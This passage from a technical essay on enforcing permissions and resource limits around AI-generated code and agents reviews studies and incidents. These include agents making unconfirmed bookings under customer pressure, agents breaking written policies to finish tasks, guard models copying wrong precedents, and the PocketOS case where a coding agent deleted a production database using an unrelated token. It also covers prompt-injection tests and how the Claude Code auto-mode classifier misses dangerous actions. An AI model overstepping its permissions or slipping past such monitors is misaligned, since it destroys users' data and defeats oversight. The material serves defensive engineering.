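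Repair seems to be easier than discovery, perhaps because someone has already said what is wrong. Liu and colleagues collected 46 access-control flaws from six web applications, each with a description, a working attack and a functional test. A repair counts only if it blocks the attack and the functional test still passes. Eight models repaired an average of 37.68% of the flaws in a single attempt. Adding simple tools for finding the right code and fixing patches that didn't apply raised the average to 66.03%. The best result was 78.99%, from Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. One patch also fixed a second flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

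If the stricter ABSENTIA count and the best repair rate applied to the same flaws, a model would find and fix about 45% of them (17/30 × 0.79). This estimate is rough because the two studies used different flaws and tools, and both covered existing applications rather than newly generated ones. A new service may be smaller and easier to search, but ABSENTIA infers the intended policy from the code. If a model left out the ownership check everywhere, little in the program would show that invoices were meant to be private.

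### The exposed Lovable databases

In March 2025 this kind of omission turned up in real applications built with Lovable, a service that generates web applications from a customer's description. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that these applications run mostly in the user's browser and rely on outside services for login and storage. The browser often sent its queries straight to a hosted PostgreSQL database, using a key in the public page. Anyone could copy that key, so the protection of customers' data depended on the database's row policies.

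In many projects those policies were missing or too weak. The page might show Alice only her own records, but an attacker could ignore the page and query the database directly. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes attackers who could read and write tables without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025) reports more than 170 exposed applications. None of these sources gives the total number of applications examined, so the count isn't a failure rate. The models behind those applications are also now old.

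Lovable disputes the CVE entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* blames the platform for insecure defaults and for not validating the policies, and reports that similar cases continue to appear. Pluto's argument seems stronger for customers who chose the service because they don't program, since they could hardly be expected to know that row policies exist.

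PostgreSQL worked as designed. Row security was available in every one of these databases, but it stays off until someone turns it on.

### Moving the check out of the handlers

The row policy from the first section makes `show_invoice` safe without any change to its code. When Bob requests invoice 1042, he gets the same "not found" error as for an invoice that doesn't exist. The policy also protects any handler the model adds later, as long as the service doesn't connect through an account that bypasses row security.

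The number of things that can go wrong also falls. Suppose the 200 endpoints share 12 tables. If the model gets each policy right with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, all 12 are right 89% of the time, compared with 13% for 200 separate checks. A wrong policy is worse than a wrong handler, because it exposes the table through every endpoint that reads it. But a person can review 12 short rules in an afternoon, and a program can check whether any table has been left out:

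```sql
SELECT relname FROM pg_class
WHERE relkind = 'r'
  AND relnamespace = 'public'::regnamespace
  AND NOT relrowsecurity;
```

This query lists the ordinary tables in PostgreSQL's default schema that have row security off. A team can run it before every release and halt the release if it returns any tables. It would catch a forgotten policy, as in the Lovable case, but not one that exists and is too permissive, such as `USING (true)`.

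Some permissions have nothing to do with rows, such as who may send a payment reminder. For these, a team can put the check in the router, the code that passes each incoming request to its handler. A default-deny router refuses every request for which nobody has stated a rule:

```python
def dispatch(user, route, args):
    rule = RULES.get(route)
    if rule is None or not rule(user, args):
        return error(403)
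    return HANDLERS[route](user, args)
```

If the model adds a handler but omits the rule, the new page fails for everyone, including Alice. The ordinary functional test now catches the omission, because a request that should succeed fails.

An agent told to make a failing test pass can do so by adding a rule that admits every logged-in user, so the team has to review changes to `RULES` separately from changes to the handlers. Every request must also go through the router. Home Assistant lacked this protection, and requests for the static file never reached the login check. The router can decide whether Alice may search invoices, but it can't easily decide which invoices the search should return, so the row policy is still needed.

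A team that can't change the application can put the check in front of it. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a proxy that intercepts each request, identifies the user from the login token or session, and looks up the object's owner in the application's own database, so claiming ownership in the request has no effect. The proxy settles most cases with a fixed comparison. It uses a language model for the cases that comparison can't settle, and to check responses for other people's data.

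Ndebugre tried this on VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable application. Without protection, 98% of the attacks succeeded. With the proxy, all 150 attacks failed and all 810 legitimate requests succeeded. A conventional web firewall, which filters requests by their form, stopped only 40% of the attacks and blocked a quarter of the legitimate requests. The proxy also stopped attacks on known flaws in three production applications. However, the 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so they show that the proxy behaves consistently, but not that it can stop untried attacks. An earlier round of deliberate attacks had exposed two ways around the proxy, which Ndebugre then closed.

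The proxy infers ownership from links between tables, so it can determine automatically that invoice 1042 belongs to Alice. If her accountant should also be able to read the invoice, but no table records that, someone has to write the rule.

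## Can a model apply permission rules itself while it runs?

The invoice service's support agent can open any invoice with `read_invoice`, and its instructions say "Show customers only their own invoices". If Bob asks for Alice's invoice, number 1042, and says she is his wife, only that instruction keeps the agent from showing it to him.

Companies write rules this way because it is quick and because some rules are hard to put into code. A model can work with an instruction like "Offer a refund if we clearly let the customer down", but a database can't. The invoice rule is easier to code because a program can check it with a single comparison. Most experiments on this subject use rules like that one, where a right answer exists and a program could find it.

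### Four roles and a database

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of the problem. They used Spider and BIRD, two public datasets that pair questions about databases with the SQL queries that answer them, and gave each database four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some tables, the third only some columns of each table, and the fourth only a few harmless tables and columns. A model received a question, a description of the database and the permissions of the person asking. It had to write the query if those permissions covered all the necessary data, and otherwise reply "Access Denied".

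A query complies with the rule when every table it uses is in *T*, the set of tables the user may read, and every column it uses from a table *t* is in *C*(*t*), the set of permitted columns in that table.

In one design, a single model made the decision and wrote the query. In another, one model wrote the query without considering permissions, and a second model, the verifier, compared it with the policy. Klisura and colleagues report the recall of each system's refusals, which is the share of forbidden questions that it refused. Subtracting recall from 1 gives the share of forbidden questions that it answered, which are the false permits:

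| Model | Spider, one model | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, one model | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 8% | 13% | 6% | 5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 42% | 12% | 17% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 16% | 39% | 13% |

The verifier reduced false permits in seven of the eight comparisons but made DeepSeek-R1 worse on Spider. When the prompts also included a few worked examples, it raised GPT-4o-mini's false permits on BIRD from 27% to 38%. The systems also refused people who had permission. On BIRD, precision, the share of refusals that were justified, was about 77% for all four models with a verifier.

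These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates should not be treated as current. To score the models, Klisura and colleagues needed correct answers, which they got from a deterministic program that compares tables and columns with the role's permissions. That program could have applied this rule in place of the models, which remains true even if newer models make fewer errors.

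### The customer who won't say yes

Other rules are about the order of events. An airline's support agent may have to describe a change and get the customer's explicit "yes" before making it. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested this rule on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays the customer and another the agent. The benchmark's policy already contained the rule, but its simulated customers agree readily. Sikaroudi therefore told them to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with words such as "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again. An agent that asked twice could still finish every task.

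The standard agent could use all its tools at any time, with only the written policy to restrain it. The other agent ran on Concordat, Sikaroudi's Python library, which tracked whether the conversation was in the *chatting* or *confirmed* state. The model could look things up in either state, but the library offered the tools for changing bookings only in the confirmed state. A conversation entered that state when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and any other customer message returned it to chatting. If the model called a tool that wasn't on offer, the library rejected the call before it had any effect.

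| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Under mild pressure, the standard agents broke the rule in roughly a quarter of the runs. In one of them, a customer who wanted to downgrade a family's flights answered the request for confirmation with the complaint above. The standard gpt-4.1 agent then created a booking nobody had asked for. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, got one, and made the right change.

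The Concordat agent could only have scored zero, because the library offers it the tools only when the customer's latest message contains an explicit yes, and Sikaroudi uses the same test to count unconfirmed changes. The test is also crude, because "yes, but not that one" would pass it, and Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use. The informative result is how often the standard agents broke the rule. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of the standard agents' unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases it was either a complaint or something that confirmed nothing, such as a user ID, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead". Counting those two as consent would lower the gpt-4.1 figure from 13 tasks to 12.

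Haiku passed seven fewer task-runs with enforcement than without it, a difference that could be chance. In 11 of the 13 task-runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent was repeatedly refused and transferred the customer to a human, while the standard agent made the change without permission. Part of the standard agent's lead therefore came from breaking the rule. Before the gpt-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi added three sentences telling the Concordat agent to restate the change and ask again. It then passed two more tasks than the standard agent, but the model had also changed, so we can't tell whether the new sentences helped.

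The benchmark missed most of these violations. In the first Haiku run, eight of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks, because τ-bench checks the final state of the database and the booking had ended up as the customer wanted.

With cooperative customers, the standard Haiku agent broke the rule in none of the 50 tasks. Neither did Claude Opus 5.5 in the 20 tasks it completed before Sikaroudi's usage quota ran out. Nobody pressured Opus in those tasks, so they provide little evidence of how it behaves under pressure. The sample is also small. An agent that broke the rule in 14% of tasks would still complete 20 tasks without a violation about 5% of the time.

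### Models that don't check and models that don't obey

A model can break a rule because it never received the information that the rule applied, or it can break a rule that was in its context. These problems have different remedies, and recent studies disagree about which is more common.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested three open models on 20 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a closely related benchmark. In some runs, the agent had an extra tool that truthfully reported whether the policy allowed a particular action. In others, the answer appeared automatically whenever the agent opened a reservation. Qwen3.8 never broke the policy, Gemma-4 broke it in at most 10% of episodes, and gpt-oss broke it in 20% to 35%, depending on the set-up. But when the answer had appeared, the agents acted against it in only one of 95 cases. Two thirds of gpt-oss's forbidden cancellations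 were of reservations it had never opened.

A second experiment supports this reading. Fayyazi and colleagues took 99 recorded conversations in which older commercial models had made a forbidden change, and let the open models continue each one from just before that point. gpt-oss made a forbidden change in 40% of the conversations, Gemma-4 in 15% and Qwen3.8 in 6%. When the researchers inserted a question asking whether the policy allowed the change, followed by the truthful answer that it did not, the three models together made the change once in 297 runs.

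The evidence covers only three models and one airline, but the effect is large. It also depends on a component that can determine whether each action is allowed. A team with such a component could have it block disallowed calls directly, instead of passing its answer to the model and relying on the model to comply. *NOMOS* (2026) takes this approach, compiling written policies into gates.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report results in *Unfinished-Bench* that seem to suggest the opposite. They built seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents and chat histories, and wrote 97 scenarios in which an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one example, finance rules require two signatures for a payment, but the agent can see that only one person has signed, and everyone else who could sign is away. The agent complies by doing what it can, stopping,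 and reporting back.

The 12 open models broke rules in internal documents in 32% of runs on average. The average rose to 44% when the software urged the agent to finish and sent it back to work each time it stopped. In 98% of those violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had another model read a sample of the transcripts, and it found that in 87 of 98 violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The agents usually cited the user's goal as justification.

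The two studies are compatible because they gave their agents different information. Fayyazi and colleagues gave the agent a verdict on the action it was about to take. Lee and colleagues gave it a general rule in one place, the status of the payment in another, and an instruction to get the job done. An agent that has copied out "two signatures" still has to conclude that this payment must wait and then prioritize that conclusion over the request.

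The averages in *Unfinished-Bench* also combine very different results from different models. Without the urging, six models broke the document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in about 6% or fewer. With the urging, rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

Where the rule is placed also matters. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the average violation rate was 4.7% without the urging and 8.5% with it. For Gemma 4 31B, moving the rule from the request into a document raised violations from 1.5% to 66%. This evidence suggests that the invoice company is right to put its sentence directly in the agent's instructions, and that it should expect more violations once it has 300 such sentences in a staff handbook.

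*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange medical care on a patient's behalf, found a similar gap between reading rules and following them. Agents opened the guidance on when to obtain consent in 76% of runs, but often broke it anyway, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. In seven difficult scenarios, agents reached every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs respected all the permissions. Each scenario contained one permission that almost every agent missed, so running the agent again or having a similar agent check its work would probably not catch the mistake.

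### When a correct decision leads to a wrong one

A model's answer depends on the whole conversation, including its own previous actions, while a gate that compares an invoice's owner with the current user gives the same answer regardless of its earlier results.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, measured what this does to permission decisions. They had 13 open models, each small enough to run on one graphics chip, act as a guard that handles requests to delete files, pay refunds or remove software packages. Each session contained ten requests. In the file sessions, the seventh request concerned a file under an active legal hold, which the guard must not delete. The third concerned either an ordinary file or a look-alike, a file whose legal hold had been lifted and which it is therefore correct to delete. The sessions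 were otherwise identical, so any difference in how a model handled the seventh request comes from the third.

| Model | Restricted item released after an ordinary item | Restricted item released after a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |

All 13 models got worse after the look-alike, though for some the change was small enough to be due to chance. The table shows each model at the sampling settings where the effect was largest, so typical rates may be lower. Newer models weren't safer as a group. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, for example, both came out in August 2026.

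To find the cause, Tian and colleagues changed the guard's recorded decision on the look-alike from "delete" to "skip" and ran the model again from the restricted file. The model then became more likely to skip the restricted file too. The same edit to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested. The guards seem to have copied their decision from a similar-looking case without checking whether the new file was still on hold. When asked for a one-word verdict before acting, most of the guards wrote that the restricted item was allowed.

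An auditor looking for the first mistake in such a session would find none before the forbidden deletion. A test that presents each request alone would also miss the problem, because Qwen3.5-9B almost never fails without a precedent.

Anyone whose request is refused can send it again, which makes the problem worse. To measure this, Tian and colleagues sent the same request in ten fresh sessions. After a correct precedent, the worst guard released the restricted item in at least one of the ten sessions for about three-quarters of cases.

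Extra training can repair this particular fault. Tian and colleagues trained the affected models on Qwen3.8-27B's decisions in sessions that paired a restricted item with a look-alike, and safe behaviour rose to nearly 100%. But the team had to discover the fault before they could fix it, and a program that reads the hold status would never have had it.

### What the strongest models do

Much of this evidence comes from small or open models, because researchers can run them cheaply and examine their internals. The best commercial models do considerably better on the available tests.

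*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) tests agents under prepared attacks as they recover from an operation with an uncertain outcome, which they may try to repeat or alter. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, finished all 288 episodes correctly. It never proposed an unauthorized action, so the protective layer under test had nothing to block.

A test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, had a similar result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Although Anthropic paid for the test, it doesn't obviously favour Anthropic's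 models, because the attacks had been tuned against an earlier one.

Language models can therefore follow permission rules, at least in ordinary cases, and a test of a few hundred such cases may no longer find a violation by the best models. But such a test can't guarantee that a model will always follow the rules. Even if all 288 episodes had been independent, a clean record would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, and the episodes came from only 24 tasks. The same model also wasn't tested with a stubborn customer or a misleading precedent.

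### A second model as the guard

If a company can't rely on a model to restrain itself, it can have another model inspect each action before it happens. Claude Code has worked this way on a large scale since Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Before that, it asked the user to approve commands one by one, unless the user had switched the prompts off.

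According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules immediately allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long set of instructions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

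A decision takes up to two steps. First the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it says block, it looks at the same material again and reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic measured both steps:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | Data theft missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
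| Quick step only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second step makes the product bearable to use, since a coding agent that has one in 12 harmless actions blocked would constantly have to find workarounds. But the second step also lets more dangerous actions through. The 52 real dangerous actions were cases where Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

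Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history, but the classifier sometimes accepted those words as permission. Treating "just do it and stop asking" as consent is much the same error.

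By August, Anthropic had stronger evidence for the classifier. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers also tired, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

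The test environment was artificial, and people may take more care with their own company's database. Still, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in normal use, which doesn't suggest that they read them closely. Adding a tired human reviewer after the classifier would have helped almost not at all, because the published counts show that the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The other 110, about 10% of the 1,053 commands, would therefore have passed both.

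Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened it against the attacks that had succeeded, and its miss rate on Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. The newer version has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the classifier is never supposed to approve, no matter what the user says. For these, it no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which is where most of the errors had occurred. But a model still has to recognise that a command belongs in the category, so a hard deny isn't a deterministic rule.

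According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November. This is probably an improvement for most users, who would otherwise have approved prompts without reading them or had no check at all. But the classifier has a miss rate of several percent on difficult cases, so it can't provide a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

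### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single command, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Almost everything known about the event comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane.

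According to Crane's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credentials problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete the volume. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* adds that the agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. The volume held production data, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume. Railway's interface did not require confirmation for the deletion. Crane later said that the data had been recovered.

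PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. When asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume, the agent said that it had guessed without verifying and had violated every principle it was given. That explanation is generated text and isn't good evidence of what caused the deletion. The rule that the agent quoted is more useful. It forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user explicitly requests them, and deleting a volume at a hosting provider isn't a git command, so a program that enforced the rule literally would have allowed the deletion. A sensible human employee would have understood that the rule covered databases too, and one would hope that a model's judgement would also do better than code here.

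TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He has a point, because if the token had followed the principle of least privilege and permitted only changes to domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion regardless of the model's reasoning.

Lambert (2026) concludes in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that a prompt puts the control in the same place as the thing it is supposed to control. In the assistant he wrote for his own use, the server holds every call to a tool that can change data until he confirms it, and it treats every tool this way unless someone has marked it read-only. Lambert thinks this kind of control would have saved PocketOS. It might have, if it had also covered direct calls to Railway's interface. Someone would still have had to read the confirmation request and refuse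 it, which Anthropic's testers did less than one time in seven.

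## Can a program or a model be trusted to keep within a resource limit?

The invoice service's second rule limits each export job to 512 MB of memory and 30 seconds. The kernel enforces this by tracking the job's memory and time as it runs. Checking the code once beforehand would be simpler, and for many programs a reviewer can establish that the code will always finish in time. For example, a loop that formats a list of 100 invoices runs 100 times. But no method works for every program, and better models won't change that, because the obstacle is mathematical.

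### The halting problem

Suppose someone had written a function `halts(program, data)` that always correctly answers whether a program finishes when it runs on some data. Anyone could then write this:

```python
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
    return
```

`contrary` takes a program, uses the function `halts` to check whether that program finishes when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` runs on itself, it loops forever if the output of `halts` is "finishes" and returns at once if the output is "never finishes". Either output is wrong, so `halts` can't exist. Alan Turing proved the essential result in 1936.

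The proof rules out a procedure that is right about every program. A tool may still answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and some systems only load programs whose bounds such a tool can confirm. But the hard cases aren't all contrived, as a loop of two lines can show:

```python
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

This loop has ended for every positive whole number tried, but nobody has proved that it always does. Real computers have finite memory, so one could in principle detect an endless loop by watching for a repeated state. However, 512 MB of memory has 2^4,294,967,296 possible states.

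A time limit makes the question easy to answer. We can find out whether a job finishes within 30 seconds by running it for that long and then stopping it, without understanding the code. This also catches the export that would finish correctly, but too late, after nine hours.

### What systems count

Systems differ in what they count and in what they do to a program that reaches the limit:

| Mechanism | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
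|---|---|---|
| Linux process limit, processor time | Seconds of processor time in one process | A signal, then the kernel kills the process |
| Linux process limit, address space | Memory addresses one process has claimed | Requests for more memory fail |
| Control group, memory | Memory used by all processes in the group | The kernel tries to free memory, then kills |
| Control group, processor | Processor time used by the group in each short period | The group waits for the next period |
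| Control group, processes | Number of processes in the group | Attempts to start another one fail |
| WebAssembly fuel | Instructions executed | The program stops or pauses |
| Ethereum gas | Instructions, each at a fixed price | The program stops and its changes are undone |

A control group sets one limit for all of a job's processes combined, whereas a process limit applies to each process separately. The group's processor quota can slow a job but never kills it. An export job limited to 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 takes longer, which protects the other jobs on the machine but makes the customer wait longer for the file.

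WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, and hosts often use it to run code they don't trust. A host can limit a program by giving it a number of units, called fuel, which the program uses up as it executes instructions. *Interrupting Wasm Execution*, part of the manual for the widely used WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime, describes this method as completely deterministic. The same program with the same fuel stops at the same place every time, unless the program itself behaves randomly. However, using fuel slows execution. The alternative, called epochs, interrupts the program when a counter, usually advanced by a timer, reaches a deadline. It is faster, but the stopping point varies. With either method, the host can end the program for good or pause it and decide later whether to continue.

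The instructions that count fuel are inside the program's own machine code, so the metering isn't literally external. But the runtime's compiler inserts them in every function and loop, and whoever writes the program, whether a person or a model, can't leave them out. Like a limit on processor time, fuel doesn't count waiting, so the host still needs a timeout. Wasmtime's *Struct Config* recommends a timeout for the whole run even with epochs.

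Ethereum is a network of thousands of computers that all run the same small programs and must agree on the results. It limits programs by counting units called gas, because a timer would stop a program at different points on different machines. Each instruction uses a set amount of gas. An addition uses 3 units, and storing a new value uses more than 20,000. The sender of a transaction chooses a gas limit and pays for all of it in advance. The machine deducts the gas for each instruction before running it. If too little gas remains, the program stops and the network keeps the payment but undoes the program's changes, whereas a killed export job may leave half a file on the disk. If the program finishes with gas left over, the sender gets a refund for the unused part.

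### Telling an agent its budget

Money is often the main resource an agent uses up, because model providers charge for every token the model reads or writes. An agent can also get stuck in a loop even when its code contains none. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000.

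Ye and Tan want every agent to run under a contract *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ), which lists, in that order, its inputs, its outputs, the skills it may use, its resource limits, its time limit, its success conditions and its stopping conditions. For each resource *i*, such as tokens or web searches, consumption *c*ᵢ must stay within a budget *b*ᵢ.

They describe two ways to apply the limits. In soft enforcement, the software shows the model how much of the resource is left and relies on the model to economise. In hard enforcement, a monitor outside the model adds up consumption after each action and stops the agent at the limit, whatever the model does.

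Hard enforcement has a difficulty that fuel and gas don't, because the monitor receives a call's token count only when the call returns. It can block the next call but can't stop one that goes over budget while running. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. They still report no violations of their "conservation law" in that experiment. As they enforced it, the law requires the budgets given to the workers to add up to no more than the total, but it doesn't limit how much the workers use.

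Their main experiment can't show what a hard token limit achieves. One agent wrote solutions to 70 programming problems, and another tested them and asked for revisions. Under contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and the prompts showed how much remained. Without a contract, they had six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. But the reported variance is too small for any contracted run to have come near 50,000 tokens, so the token limit never stopped a run. The reduction must have come from fewer rounds, the prompts, or both. The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

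*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) reports an experiment on coding agents that independently varied whether a token cap was enforced and what the agent was told about it. One condition used a placebo sentence with no useful content. Under an enforced cap, telling the agent its budget had no effect beyond that of the placebo, and the cap determined how many repairs the agent completed. Without an enforced cap, agents that were told a budget used modestly fewer tokens.

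Anthropic offers both advisory and enforced limits. *Task budgets* describes the advisory kind, in which Claude regulates its own token use over a long task and tries to finish gracefully, for instance by summarising its findings. OpenRouter also calls this setting advisory and notes that it enforces no hard cap. The example in Anthropic's manual combines a task budget of 64,000 tokens with a hard limit of 128,000 on a single response, so one response could in principle use twice the budget. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) introduces the enforced kind, a cap on the cost of a session at list prices. When a session reaches the cap, the platform pauses it, and the customer can raise the cap to let it continue.

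Pausing an agent at its limit does less harm than halting it, because an agent stopped without warning may not have submitted its work. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable programs that use few resources, and the software stopped many runs at that limit. The paper repeated those runs without the cut-off, and some agents did much better. Most of the weak results had other causes, though, and some agents submitted poor solutions before using up their budget.

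### Can a model estimate what it still needs?

Soft enforcement assumes that a model can plan its resource use, which requires a rough estimate of how much the rest of the task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could make this estimate. They recorded each model working on a task without a budget. Then they replayed the recording to the same model, stopping after every turn to show it how much it had used and ask how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that required several searches, real software problems from GitHub, and managing a simulated warehouse.

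| Model | GitHub problems solved | GitHub estimates containing the true figure | Tokens saved on failed runs, all tasks | False alarms in successful runs, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 38.8% | 4.9% |

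Across all the tasks, success and the quality of the estimates were only weakly related. The model that best estimated GitHub costs ranked only fourth at solving the problems. Gemini had the highest hit rate, 50.2% in the warehouse task, so about half of its ranges there still missed.

When the models missed, they guessed too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and task. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. This optimism is bad for soft enforcement because an agent that expects to finish soon has little reason to economise.

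The estimates still have some use. The last two columns of the table show what would happen if the software stopped a run as soon as the model labeled it impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Opus 4.7 labeled only 62 of its 169 failed runs impossible, so the other 107 would have continued until something else stopped them.

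For the warehouse, Lin and colleagues also tried a formula that assumes resource use continues at the same rate. If a run of *T* turns has used *C* after *k* turns, the formula predicts that it will use (*C*/*k*) × *T* − *C* more. The models usually predicted the space the stock would take up better than the formula did, but the formula was often about as good at predicting spending. All five models now have newer versions, which may estimate better. Training also helps, but only partly. One small model learned to judge correctly about 90% of the time whether a puzzle was still feasible, but its ranges for resource use contained the true value only 47% of the time.

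### Sixty-three overruns

Sajjad Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases in which agents spent more than their users expected. They come from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and April 2026. He chose projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub that either had a budget setting or had already received a complaint about runaway costs, and searched their public bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates, made up of the 63 confirmed cases and 47 others, which are mostly developers' admissions that a limit was missing and requests to add a limit.

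Khan looked for projects with cost problems, so the catalogue can't show how common such problems are, only that they recur in independently built projects. He found no case in which a budget overrun was prevented before a user had paid for it, but a search through complaints is unlikely to find one. Most losses were far smaller than $47,000. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150, and another user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code.

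Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see properly | 22 |
| Context that kept growing, so each call cost more | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No budget limit in the software | 12 |
| Several workers spending at once | 11 |
| Settings silently dropped before they reached the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media using far more tokens than expected | 6 |

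A second person who sorted the same reports agreed only moderately with these categories, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, few of the causes involve a model's willingness to save money. In one report, a component that observed the agent made single calls of up to 2 million tokens, which no instruction to the agent would have prevented.

Many frameworks limit the wrong quantity. Khan gave five common set-ups a task that kept retrying, with a spending cap of two cents. Three limited only the number of steps or turns, and a step can cost almost anything. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical, so they provide one clear demonstration per set-up rather than a measured failure rate.

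### Reserving the money first

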